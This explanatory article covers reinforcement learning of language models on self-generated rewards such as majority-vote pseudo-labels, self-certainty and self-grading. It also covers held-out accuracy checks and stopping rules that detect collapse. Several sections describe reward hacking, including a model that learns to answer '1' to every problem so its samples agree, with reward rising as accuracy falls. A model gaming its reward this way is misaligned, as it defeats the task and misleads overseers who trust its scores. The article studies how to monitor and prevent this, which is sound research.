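# Held-out accuracy checks as alarms for language models trained on their own reward

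## What a self-generated reward is, and how a held-out check watches it

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers a question several times, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from a separate program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Collecting known answers costs money, and for some questions nobody has them. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore trained models on a *self-generated reward*, a score computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities without a trusted answer to check against.

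Training a model on its own reward often works, at least for a while. But the reward can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall, so the reward curve alone doesn't reveal the decline. The obvious precaution is to keep some problems with known answers out of the training data, test the model on them during the run, and act when reward and accuracy diverge. How well this works depends on exactly what the developers measure and what they have agreed to do about the result.

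### The training loop

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the many published algorithms down to one recipe. Sample some questions, have the model generate a set of answers to each, have an external source label the answers good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the result. For a question $x$ with $M$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the update is

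$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\eta}{M}\,\big(Z_1 g_1 + Z_2 g_2 + \dots + Z_M g_M\big), \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to answer $y_i$, and $\eta$ for the step size. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y_i$ more likely. The weight $Z_i$, usually called the advantage, determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. A simple choice is the answer's reward minus the average reward of its group, $Z_i = r_i - \bar r$. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In both cases, an answer gets a positive weight only if its reward is above the group average, and a group whose answers all have the same reward contributes nothing to the update.

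Davis and Recht show that when the labels mark correct answers, the common algorithms all perform gradient ascent on some increasing function of the probability of answering correctly. The arithmetic does not depend on what the labels mean, so if another fixed label replaces correctness, the same update raises the probability of whatever that label marks. Self-generated rewards change only the labelling step of the training loop.

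### Three ways to score without an answer key

With a trusted answer $a^*$, the reward is 1 if the model's final answer equals $a^*$ and 0 otherwise. The best-known substitute replaces $a^*$ with a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most frequent final answer as if it were correct, and rewarded agreement with it:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_j) = a] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

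The winning answer is the *pseudo-label*. It needs only a plurality of the votes, so "majority" is a loose name. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, proposed essentially the same loop at about the same time. Both groups relied on the observation that a model's answers are more often right when it agrees with itself. But the reward measures only agreement, and *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes the method as reinforcing that agreement whether or not the answer is correct.

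A second family needs no vote, because it scores each answer by how confident the model was while writing it. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary $V$. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a quantity called self-certainty. It is the average distance between a uniform distribution $U$, under which every token is equally likely, and the model's actual distribution $p_t$ at each position $t$ of the answer:

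$$\text{self-certainty}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V| \, p_t(v)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A close relative rewards low entropy, entropy being a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

$$r_H(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v).$$

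If a model with a toy vocabulary of two tokens gives each a probability of one half, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is about 0.69. If it gives one of them 0.9, self-certainty rises to about 0.51 and entropy drops to about 0.33, so both rewards go up. This happens whether or not the favored token is correct, because neither formula includes the true answer.

In the third approach, the model grades its own work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) showed an evaluator the problem and the finished solution and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". In their first experiment, the evaluator was the model being trained, with its current parameters, so every training update also changed the evaluator.

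All three rewards have improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, training on the vote raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. Zhao and colleagues raised a three-billion-parameter model from 54.4 to 61.2 percent on MATH500, a 500-problem test, where training on trusted answers reached 63.6. Rentschler and Roberts raised accuracy on a set of grade-school problems from roughly 30 percent to over 90. People use these rewards because they work, and a check that simply forbade them would lose these gains.

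### One question, eight samples

Suppose the true answer to a question is 15, and the model samples eight answers. Five are 12, two are 15 and one is 9.

The vote makes 12 the pseudo-label, so the five samples that say 12 receive 1 and the other three receive 0. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, while the accuracy is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting the mean reward gives each 12 a weight of +0.375 in the update and every other answer a weight of −0.625, so the update pushes each of the two correct 15s down as hard as the incorrect 9. Rewarding the samples against a trusted answer would have given each 15 a weight of +0.75 and every other answer −0.25.

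We can calculate how far the push goes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) considered a step that maximises the vote reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. The best solution multiplies the odds of the voted answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a 12 rise from 5 to 3 to about 4.5 to 1, or from 62.5 to about 82 percent. A real update moves the model only part of that distance, but 12 then wins the next vote by a wider margin and the push repeats. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle, with a popular wrong answer gaining vote share from round to round.

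After enough rounds, all eight samples give the answer 12. The mean reward is 1 and the accuracy is 0. Every sample now has the same reward, so every weight is zero and the question no longer changes the model. Switching to the answer key would not help, because all eight samples would score 0 and the weights would again be zero. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes this as a general limit of right-or-wrong rewards on hard problems. If the alarm sounds only now, further training on the same samples cannot repair the model's answer to this question. The remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

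If the true answer is instead 12, the samples and the vote stay the same, and the mean reward again climbs from 0.625 to 1. This time accuracy also climbs from 0.625 to 1. The reward curve is identical in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the curve alone.

In a real run, each update combines contributions from many questions, so the eight-sample example shows what the reward favours on a single question but does not predict what happens to the whole run. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that, at batches of 64 to 128 questions, under 1 percent of the change in a question's output came from that question's own contribution to the update. Among 76 questions on which the majority was wrong, the combined update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82 percent, by a first-order estimate. Wrong votes largely cancel out when they pull in unrelated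 directions, but they add up when the errors follow a shared rule.

The same finding suggests that held-out questions can help monitor a run. If the model's answers to a question change mostly because of training on other questions, then its answers to questions that never enter training should change too. Wilson and colleagues observed this in held-out questions, where wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as fresh sampling alone would produce. Harmful changes should spread to held-out questions in the same way.

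### Label accuracy, reward accuracy and the gap

Three measurements compare a self-generated reward with the truth, and they can disagree badly.

*Label accuracy* is the share of questions whose pseudo-label matches the trusted answer. *Reward accuracy* is the share of samples whose self-generated reward equals the reward that a trusted answer would have given. The *gap* is the mean self-generated reward minus true accuracy, both measured on the same problems and on a scale from 0 to 1.

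In the example the pseudo-label is wrong, so label accuracy is 0. The five 12s receive a reward of 1 but should receive 0, the two 15s receive 0 but should receive 1, and only the 9 is rewarded correctly, so reward accuracy is 1/8. The gap is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375. The table also shows the outcome after training, the case where 12 is correct, and two other possible splits of eight samples.

| Eight samples | True answer | Mean reward | Accuracy | Gap | Label accuracy | Reward accuracy |
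|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| five 12, two 15, one 9 | 15 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| eight 12 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| five 12, two 15, one 9 | 12 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| eight 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| two 12, then 15, 9, 7, 20, 31 and 4 once each | 15 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.625 |
| four 12, four 15, tie broken towards 12 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth row shows why label accuracy can look alarming when most of the rewards are correct. The vote is wrong, but the wrong answers are scattered. Five of them match neither the pseudo-label nor the true answer, so they correctly receive 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, they found an initial label accuracy of 37 percent and a reward accuracy of 92 percent, with the model's most frequent answer making up 16.6 percent of its predictions. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar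 gap on the same exam, with a label accuracy of 16.56 percent and a reward accuracy of 71.71 percent.

These high figures may be misleading. When a model is right about 13 percent of the time, a rule that gave every sample 0 would have a reward accuracy of about 87 percent but teach the model nothing. High reward accuracy on hard problems may therefore mostly reflect the many wrong samples that even this rule would score correctly. Reward accuracy also falls as the model settles on a wrong pseudo-label, because on such a question it equals 1 minus the pseudo-label's vote share minus the share of correct samples. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that the vote is a reliable reward only while the correct answer holds the majority.

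The last row of the table exposes a weakness of the gap. Four samples receive 1 and deserve 0, four receive 0 and deserve 1, and the errors cancel to a gap of zero although every single reward is wrong. For any reward of 0 or 1, let $f_+$ be the share of samples rewarded by mistake and $f_-$ the share denied a reward by mistake. Then

$$\text{gap} = f_+ - f_-, \qquad 1 - \text{reward accuracy} = f_+ + f_-.$$

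With the majority vote, the gap is never negative on any question, because no answer has more votes than the pseudo-label. The gap is zero when the pseudo-label is right, so a positive average gap comes entirely from questions where the pseudo-label is wrong.

The other two kinds of reward need preparation before they can be compared with accuracy. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so subtracting an accuracy from it gives a meaningless number. He and colleagues handle confidence scores by treating the most confident answer to each question as the pseudo-label and reporting its accuracy. The self-grading reward of Rentschler and Roberts is the logarithm of a probability, so each reward has to be converted back to a probability before averaging. Two answers with "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5, but averaging their logarithms and then converting gives 0.3.

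### Why the gap cannot stand in for the two curves

A large gap between the reward and the true score is not enough reason to stop a run, as Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. If the reward equals the true score plus a constant, the gap is as large as the constant, but the reward still ranks every answer exactly as the true score would. Subtracting the group average during training removes the constant. Self-certainty contains such a constant, a term that depends only on vocabulary size, and He and colleagues note that it has no effect on the gradients.

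Something close to this happens in practice. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small model on 1,758 hard problems with a judge that estimated the probability of a correct answer. The judge was a separate and much larger model, so its reward was not self-generated, but the comparison with the truth works the same way. Its mean reward was 0.28 where the true accuracy was 0.17. Despite that gap of 0.11, the trained model gained 1.9 points on MATH500. (Whether answers scored at 0.28 are right 28 percent of the time is a matter of calibration, which is a measurement of its own.)

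A steady gap can also hide a decline. If the reward slides from 0.7 to 0.5 while accuracy slides from 0.6 to 0.4, the gap stays at 0.1 but the model has become much worse. The gap can also grow while the model improves, as when the reward goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and accuracy from 0.4 to 0.6. Wahi suggests also reporting the gap's change since the start of training, which removes a fixed offset, but says neither number replaces the two curves. The pattern to worry about is a rising reward with falling accuracy, which he and his colleagues saw in run after run, following an initial rise in both. One has to plot both curves to see it.

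### From a measurement to a tripwire

A check is *grounded* if it compares the model's answers with trusted answers or with an external test, such as running a program or using a proof checker. A compiler, as He and colleagues observe, does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. A second language model's approval does not count as grounded, however capable that model is, because training may lead to wrong answers that both models approve. A grounded check can still miss errors. For example, a check that compares only final numbers will pass a solution that reaches the right number through broken reasoning. Wahi asks that every study state what its independent check measures and not assume the check is always right.

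A check is *held out* if its problems are never used to compute the training reward. This is separate from being grounded. The rise to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 in *TTRL* is grounded but not held out, because Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, without their answers, and then scored the model against the official answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor had both kinds of measurement. In every run they checked the model's answers to the training problems against the answer key and logged the result, which had zero weight in the reward except in the one run that trained on the key. They also tested on MATH500, after removing every training problem whose text matched a test problem. They still found that 8 of the 500 test problems had appeared in the data they used to calibrate the judge, and they reported a second score without those 8.

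To measure the gap between reward and accuracy on held-out problems, researchers must also run the vote or self-grading on those problems, without updating the model on the results. Studies often skip this. Shafayat and colleagues, for example, plotted the reward on training problems alongside accuracy on held-out tests. That is enough to show the two curves moving in opposite directions, but the distance between them partly reflects how hard each set of problems is.

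Logging a measurement with zero weight does not change the training run. The log becomes a *tripwire* when someone sets a threshold and a response before the run begins. For example, one could test the model on 500 held-out problems every 20 steps, then stop and restore the best checkpoint if accuracy falls more than four points below its best value on two tests in a row. Shafayat and colleagues propose a modest version that uses a small labelled validation set to decide when to stop.

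The alarm threshold has to account for noise in the accuracy measurements. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated the same checkpoint twice on MATH500 and got 74.85 and 73.90 percent, and they estimated the uncertainty for each evaluated checkpoint at about ±1.8 points. An alarm set to detect a one-point drop could therefore go off when the model hasn't changed, while one set at fifteen points would miss most of a decline before going off.

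Rentschler and Roberts remark that early stopping on validation accuracy can avoid the collapse but does not fix the underlying weakness in the reward, so a restart from the saved checkpoint with the same reward should be expected to run into the same trouble. Using the held-out score to choose which checkpoint to keep also lets that score influence the result it was supposed to measure.

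## Stopping a run with one per cent of the labels: Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues recommend the small labelled validation set in response to a run that went wrong. They call their version of the majority-vote loop Self-Rewarded Training. They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing 16 problems per update and sampling 32 answers to each. They used three training sets: DAPO, with 17,398 problems taken mostly from a competition-training website; MATH, with 12,000 problems; and 919 problems from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023. For each set they also trained a second copy of the model on trusted answers. During training they tested both copies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another American competition, averaging over 32 answers per problem.

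On MATH and the old AIME problems, training on the vote worked about as well as training on the trusted answers. On all three sets, the vote-trained model's peak accuracy was roughly double the starting model's. On DAPO, the two copies improved together for a few hundred steps. The vote-trained copy peaked somewhere between steps 400 and 600, at about 75 percent of the accuracy the other copy eventually reached, and then got much worse, while the copy trained on trusted answers kept improving slowly.

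### One answer to every problem

When accuracy began to fall, the training reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. By step 1,200 the model was writing incoherent text and then giving the final answer 1, whatever the problem. This earns a perfect reward because all 32 samples agree. The vote doesn't check whether an answer fits its question, so ignoring the question is one of the best solutions, and on hard problems it may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

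At 16 problems per update, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps. The peak therefore came roughly halfway through the first pass, so repetition can't explain the decline. The step count also makes the AIME result less reassuring. Ten passes through its 919 problems take only about 570 steps, so that run ended around the point where the DAPO run peaked. On MATH, accuracy collapsed once training went beyond two passes, or about 1,500 steps.

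Accuracy stayed up when Shafayat and colleagues trained on a much smaller set, just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on an answer to nearly every problem, and the reward levelled off. They guess that the model can settle 30 problems one at a time, after which its samples all agree and the updates vanish. With a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes the easiest way to make its samples agree.

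Models fail at different points in training, so a developer can't take a safe number of steps from somebody else's run. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model in the same study, was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO. But *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline after an early peak on MATH with three other Qwen models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that, of the models it tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised in mathematics, stayed stable under vote training.

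### One percent held out

As a remedy, Shafayat and colleagues kept 1 percent of DAPO out of training and stopped where accuracy on it was highest. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that step. Because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the held-out sets, they conclude that any one of them could have been used to decide when to stop.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a decline on a few problems reflects a general decline. But the sets all consist of competition mathematics with short final answers, and a model that answers 1 to everything fails on all of them at once. A narrower fault might appear in one set well before the others. The stopping point was also chosen in hindsight, when the peak was easy to find because accuracy had already fallen for several hundred steps. A developer in the middle of a run has to decide whether one lower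 score means anything, and the paper gives no threshold or waiting period for that decision.

Two other remedies are meant to prevent the collapse. In the first, the starting model votes on every problem before training, and those pseudo-labels never change. The model can then no longer raise its reward by agreeing on the answer 1, because that answer is rewarded only where the original vote was 1. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the ordinary version's best. However, mistakes in the original pseudo-labels stay in the reward throughout training.

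The second remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues chose these problems either by the starting model's accuracy, which needs labels for the whole set, or by the size of the majority among its answers, which needs none. Neither version collapsed in three passes, again about 1,090 steps, and both reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with trusted answers. The mean reward quickly settled near 0.9, which left little room for further learning, and Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run might still collapse. Training on the same easy problems also prevented collapse in Qwen3-14B-Base. Both remedies look useful, but confirming that they had worked required trusted answers.

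### What 174 problems can detect

One percent of 17,398 is 174 problems. If the model answers each of them once and gets 40 percent right, the standard error, meaning the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{174}} \approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 percentage points. A 95 percent interval is about 7 points either side. This is plenty for noticing that a model has started answering 1 to everything. It is poor for noticing the first few points of a decline.

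Verma (2026) used even fewer questions in one check reported in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book-length record of training runs on one or a few processors. A search agent's best checkpoint scored 66.7 percent on about 36 questions from one trivia set, but the score was 55.6 percent on 500 questions. Verma puts the 95 percent interval at about 16 points either side for 36 questions and 4.4 for 500, and found that neighbouring checkpoints swapped rank under the larger check.

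The developer may have no more labels, but can always sample more answers to the same problems. How much this helps depends on what the developer wants to know. Sampling error has two sources: the choice of problems, some of which are harder for this model than others, and the luck of each individual answer. With $n$ problems and $k$ answers to each,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{problems}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{k}\right).$$

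$V_{\text{problems}}$ is the variance, across problems, of the model's chance of getting each one right. $V_{\text{answers}}$ is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong answer to a given problem. The two add up to 0.24 when accuracy is 40 percent. Suppose each is 0.12. Increasing $k$ shrinks only the contribution of $V_{\text{answers}}$ to the error, so 32 answers per problem reduce the error from 3.7 points to 2.7.

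But a tripwire compares checkpoints, and both can be tested on the same problems. If the 174 problems happen to be hard, they are hard for both checkpoints, so that part of the error cancels in the difference in accuracy. If the two checkpoints are equally likely to solve each problem, the error of the difference is $\sqrt{2V_{\text{answers}}/(nk)}$.

| Answers per problem | Error of one accuracy | Error of a difference, separate problems | Error of a difference, same problems | Answers generated per check |
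|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 points | 5.3 points | 3.7 points | 174 |
| 8 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 1.3 points | 1,392 |
| 32 | 2.7 points | 3.8 points | 0.7 points | 5,568 |

With eight answers per problem, a four-point fall is three standard errors instead of one. The extra answers are worth generating, since a training step in Self-Rewarded Training already generates 512. Checking every 50 steps adds about 5 percent to the generation work with eight answers per problem, and about 22 percent with 32. The amount of compute still matters. Shafayat and colleagues left MATH500 out of most of their tests because generating 32 answers to each problem took too much of it.

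Pairing helps even with a single answer per problem, if one keeps the result for each problem. Say one checkpoint gets 70 of the 174 problems right and a later one gets 56. Compared as two separate percentages, the fall of 8 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Suppose the records show that 24 problems went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. Only these 34 carry information about a change. If the model were no better or worse, they should split about evenly, and a difference of 14 is about 2.4 standard errors. This is McNemar's test, which Verma recommends for scores on the same examples.

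The smaller error applies only to whether accuracy has changed on these problems. Generalizing to other problems brings back some of the first kind of variation, because training may help on some problems and hurt on others. The shared peak across the test sets is the best evidence that this didn't matter much on DAPO.

### Twenty chances to be wrong

A run of 1,000 steps with a check every 50 has 20 checks. If each has a 5 percent chance of sounding an alarm when nothing is wrong, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

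$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The checks in a real run aren't independent, because they share problems and often a reference checkpoint, so the exact figure will differ, but the difficulty remains. An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed beforehand (*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, 2026), and a developer who stops at the first significant result breaks that assumption. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a fixed-sample test repeated without end will eventually raise a false alarm even on a perfectly stable model.

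*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in a related setting, automated evaluation of language models, with trusted items mixed into the stream. Nothing had changed in any of the streams, but the usual rolling test raised an alarm on 75 percent of those from one dataset and 67 percent of those from another.

If the number of checks is known in advance, one can divide the 5 percent equally among them. With 20 checks, each gets 0.25 percent, and a fall has to reach about 2.8 standard errors to count, instead of about 1.6. This method is simple and safe, but it makes small declines harder to detect and does not cover a twenty-first check.

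A *sequential test* allows any number of checks. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the probability of such a test *ever* raising an alarm under normal conditions to be no more than a chosen level $\alpha$. One way to meet this requirement is to keep a running score called an e-process. As *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains, the score starts at 1, and each round of evidence multiplies it by a factor that must average at most 1 if nothing is wrong.

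The test works like a bet that the model has got worse. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair at best has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins, however long they play. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being false, no matter how often the developer checks. In *Who Drifted*, a test of this kind gave false alarms on 3 percent of the unchanged streams and caught between 83 and 100 percent of the real changes.

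### Three stopping rules on one curve

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of a *patience rule*. Training stops when the held-out score has not strictly improved for $T$ checks in a row, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint so far. A *drop-from-best rule* stops training when the score falls a set amount below its best. The version used here is the one from the earlier example, which stops training when the score is more than four points below its best on two checks in a row.

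The sequential test compares the current model with a reference. Suppose the developers decide beforehand to freeze the best checkpoint so far as the reference at step 400. At each later check, both models answer all 174 problems afresh. Each problem that only the reference gets right multiplies the score by 1.2, and each problem that only the current model gets right multiplies it by 0.8. The alarm sounds if the score reaches 20. As long as the current model is at least as accurate as the reference on these problems, the factor by which a check multiplies the score averages no more than 1, so the guarantee holds. The reference answers afresh each time because, if it was chosen for lucky guesses, reusing them would make every later checkpoint look worse.

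The numbers below are invented, with one answer per problem at each check.

| Step | Right, of 174 | Accuracy | Points below best | Only reference right | Only current right | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 25.9% | – | | | |
| 50 | 49 | 28.2% | – | | | |
| 100 | 56 | 32.2% | – | | | |
| 150 | 61 | 35.1% | – | | | |
| 200 | 58 | 33.3% | 1.7 | | | |
| 250 | 60 | 34.5% | 0.6 | | | |
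| 300 | 66 | 37.9% | – | | | |
| 350 | 69 | 39.7% | – | | | |
| 400 | 72 | 41.4% | – | reference frozen | | 1 |
| 450 | 67 | 38.5% | 2.9 | 20 | 21 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 69 | 39.7% | 1.7 | 22 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 550 | 66 | 37.9% | 3.4 | 24 | 18 | 0.32 |
| 600 | 60 | 34.5% | 6.9 | 28 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 650 | 47 | 27.0% | 14.4 | 36 | 12 | 58 |
| 700 | 30 | 17.2% | 24.1 | | | |

With a patience of two checks, the run ends at step 250, and the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 150 and misses the later rise to 41 percent. With a patience of four, the run ends at step 600 and the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 400. The drop-from-best rule fires at step 650, after checks at 6.9 and 14.4 points below the best, and the developer again keeps step 400. The sequential test also fires at step 650. Its score at step 600 is only 1.2, because the evidence of decline has barely offset the earlier checks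 in which the model looked healthy.

On this curve the impatient rule does the most damage, and the other three choices save the same checkpoint. Those three would behave differently on a run where nothing goes wrong. With one answer per problem and the variances assumed earlier, an unchanging model's score on a fixed set of problems varies by about 2.6 points from check to check. The best of ten checks will average 4 points above the true accuracy by luck alone, so the best checkpoint's own score is too high to report as its accuracy. An ordinary check is then about four points below the best, and a long plateau will eventually trigger the four-point rule. With 32 answers per problem, this excess is about 0.7 points, and four points becomes a sensible threshold. Only the sequential test has a limit on false alarms that doesn't depend on such estimates.

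That limit does not cover how quickly the alarm sounds. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which builds alarms for models that keep adapting after deployment, treats the delay before a true alarm as a separate problem. Its alarms sound only when performance has fallen beyond a tolerance chosen by the user. A tolerance would make sense here too, since few developers would abandon a run over a half-point drop in accuracy.

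If every checkpoint is on disk, stopping 200 steps late wastes 200 steps of computing, while stopping too early can lose most of the improvement. This favours long patience. Verma found that the training reward and held-out scores trailed changes in the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps, a lag that two checks at 50-step intervals barely cover, and advises waiting longer than the lag measured on one's own runs.

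The most patient option is to finish the planned run and choose a checkpoint afterwards. Apicella and colleagues compared this with stopping at a patience of 20 passes through the data, using small classifiers trained on 26 tabular datasets. With the standard training loss, the 95th-percentile shortfall in accuracy from the best checkpoint on the test data was 10.4 percent when they used validation accuracy only to choose a checkpoint after the full run, and 19.8 percent when they also used it to decide when to stop. Apicella and colleagues warn against assuming that the results carry over, and their classifiers are very different from language models. Still, the reason for the gap is the same as in the invented curve, where a score can be good enough to rank finished checkpoints but too noisy to decide when to end a run.

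### Models with no good stopping point

All these rules rely on accuracy rising before it falls. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, found that whether it rises first depends on the model. They trained four models on DAPO with five rewards that need no trusted answer, built from the model's uncertainty, the length of its response, or both. All five rewards eventually failed on the validation set. Where accuracy improved at first, they stopped training at the peak and tested that checkpoint.

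This worked very well for Qwen3-8B. Rewarding only short answers raised average accuracy over six mathematics tests from 41.0 to 63.1 percent, slightly above the 62.6 percent from training on trusted answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from the start under all five rewards. Zhang and colleagues count a run as a complete collapse only if accuracy declines from the start, and they report no scores for such runs because the untrained model was the best one available. Even trusted answers raised this model's accuracy only from 24.9 to 26.4 percent, so perhaps no reward could have improved it much.

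DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell in between. With four of the rewards, it improved very briefly and then declined fast. The best checkpoints averaged between 44.0 and 44.7 percent, against 43.9 for the starting model and 47.4 with trusted answers. An increase of 0.1 points is no reason to prefer the trained model. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the model on their validation problems every five steps, and a check every 50 steps might have missed the peak. Training with the fifth reward, which favored length as well as confidence, collapsed on this model and both Qwen3 models.

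A held-out check is still useful on a model like Llama, as long as the first measurement comes before the first update. Early stopping can only choose among a run's checkpoints, and here the best one was the original model, at step 0. If the first measurement comes at step 50, the rule will keep a model that is already damaged. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* describes the question of when training without labels works as still unsettled, so the first few checks on an untried model also test whether it works there.

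### A guarantee, and what it costs

The rules so far stop a run only after accuracy falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that one can stop a run before then, without measuring accuracy during it. But someone must first set a limit on how far the training reward departs from the true goal.

They study simulated worlds with a finite number of states and actions. A policy, or way of behaving, is represented by a vector $\eta$ that lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its total reward is the dot product of $\eta$ with the reward function. The true reward $R_0$ and the training reward $R_1$ are therefore two directions in the same space, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. Training moves $\eta$ in the direction of $R_1$ until it reaches the boundary of what any policy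 can do, then moves it along the boundary. Each new piece of boundary turns the path further from $R_1$. The path may eventually start to move backwards along $R_0$, so that the true reward falls while the training reward still rises.

If the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, the rule is to stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert.$$

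$J_1(\pi_i)$ is the total training reward of policy $\pi_i$, so the left side is the training reward gained per unit of movement. The length of $R_1$ counts only the directions in which policies can differ. If the path makes an angle $\varphi$ with $R_1$, the gain per unit is $\cos(\varphi)\lVert R_1 \rVert$. In the worst case, the true reward lies $\theta$ beyond $R_1$, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ from the path. It starts to fall when that angle passes 90 degrees, which happens exactly when $\cos\varphi$ drops below $\sin\theta$. If the rewards may differ by 30 degrees, training stops when the training reward is growing at less than half its greatest possible rate. If they may differ by 60 degrees, training stops below 87 percent of that rate.

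Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds, randomly generated worlds and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule has to stop training as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall, and most of them would have kept rising. Stopping this early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of the world. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

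The guarantee holds only if the real angle is within the assumed limit. If the angle is larger, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule, but setting the limit too high stops training earlier than necessary. They suggest estimating the angle from expensive evaluations of the true reward, so the method still needs trusted answers, though before training instead of during it.

It's hard to see how to apply this guarantee directly to a majority vote, because the proof requires one fixed training reward. The vote changes with the model, and in the collapse on DAPO it ended up rewarding an answer unrelated to the question. The variant with pseudo-labels fixed in advance does meet the requirement, but one would still have to estimate $\eta$ for a language model, whose possible states include every partial answer it could write. For now, the guarantee is best read as an explanation of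 why the decline happens and how much is lost by being cautious.

### A correct alarm and a wrong diagnosis

One failure in Verma's book shows what can happen after a check has worked. The model was a search agent with four billion parameters that looked up documents to answer questions. Its reward was hand-built rather than self-generated. One part measured how well the final answer overlapped with the trusted answer. A second part rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text, and three penalties discouraged excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed commands. The total was a weighted sum, so a wrong answer could still earn the points for using the retrieved text and avoid the penalties.

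At step 500, the agent's average held-out accuracy, counting only exact matches, was about 26.8 percent. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while held-out accuracy had fallen to about 19.9 percent. At step 1,302 the run broke down completely, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma's narrative dates the split between reward and accuracy to that step, but it appears in the measurements at least 300 steps earlier. A four-point tripwire could have ended the run before the breakdown.

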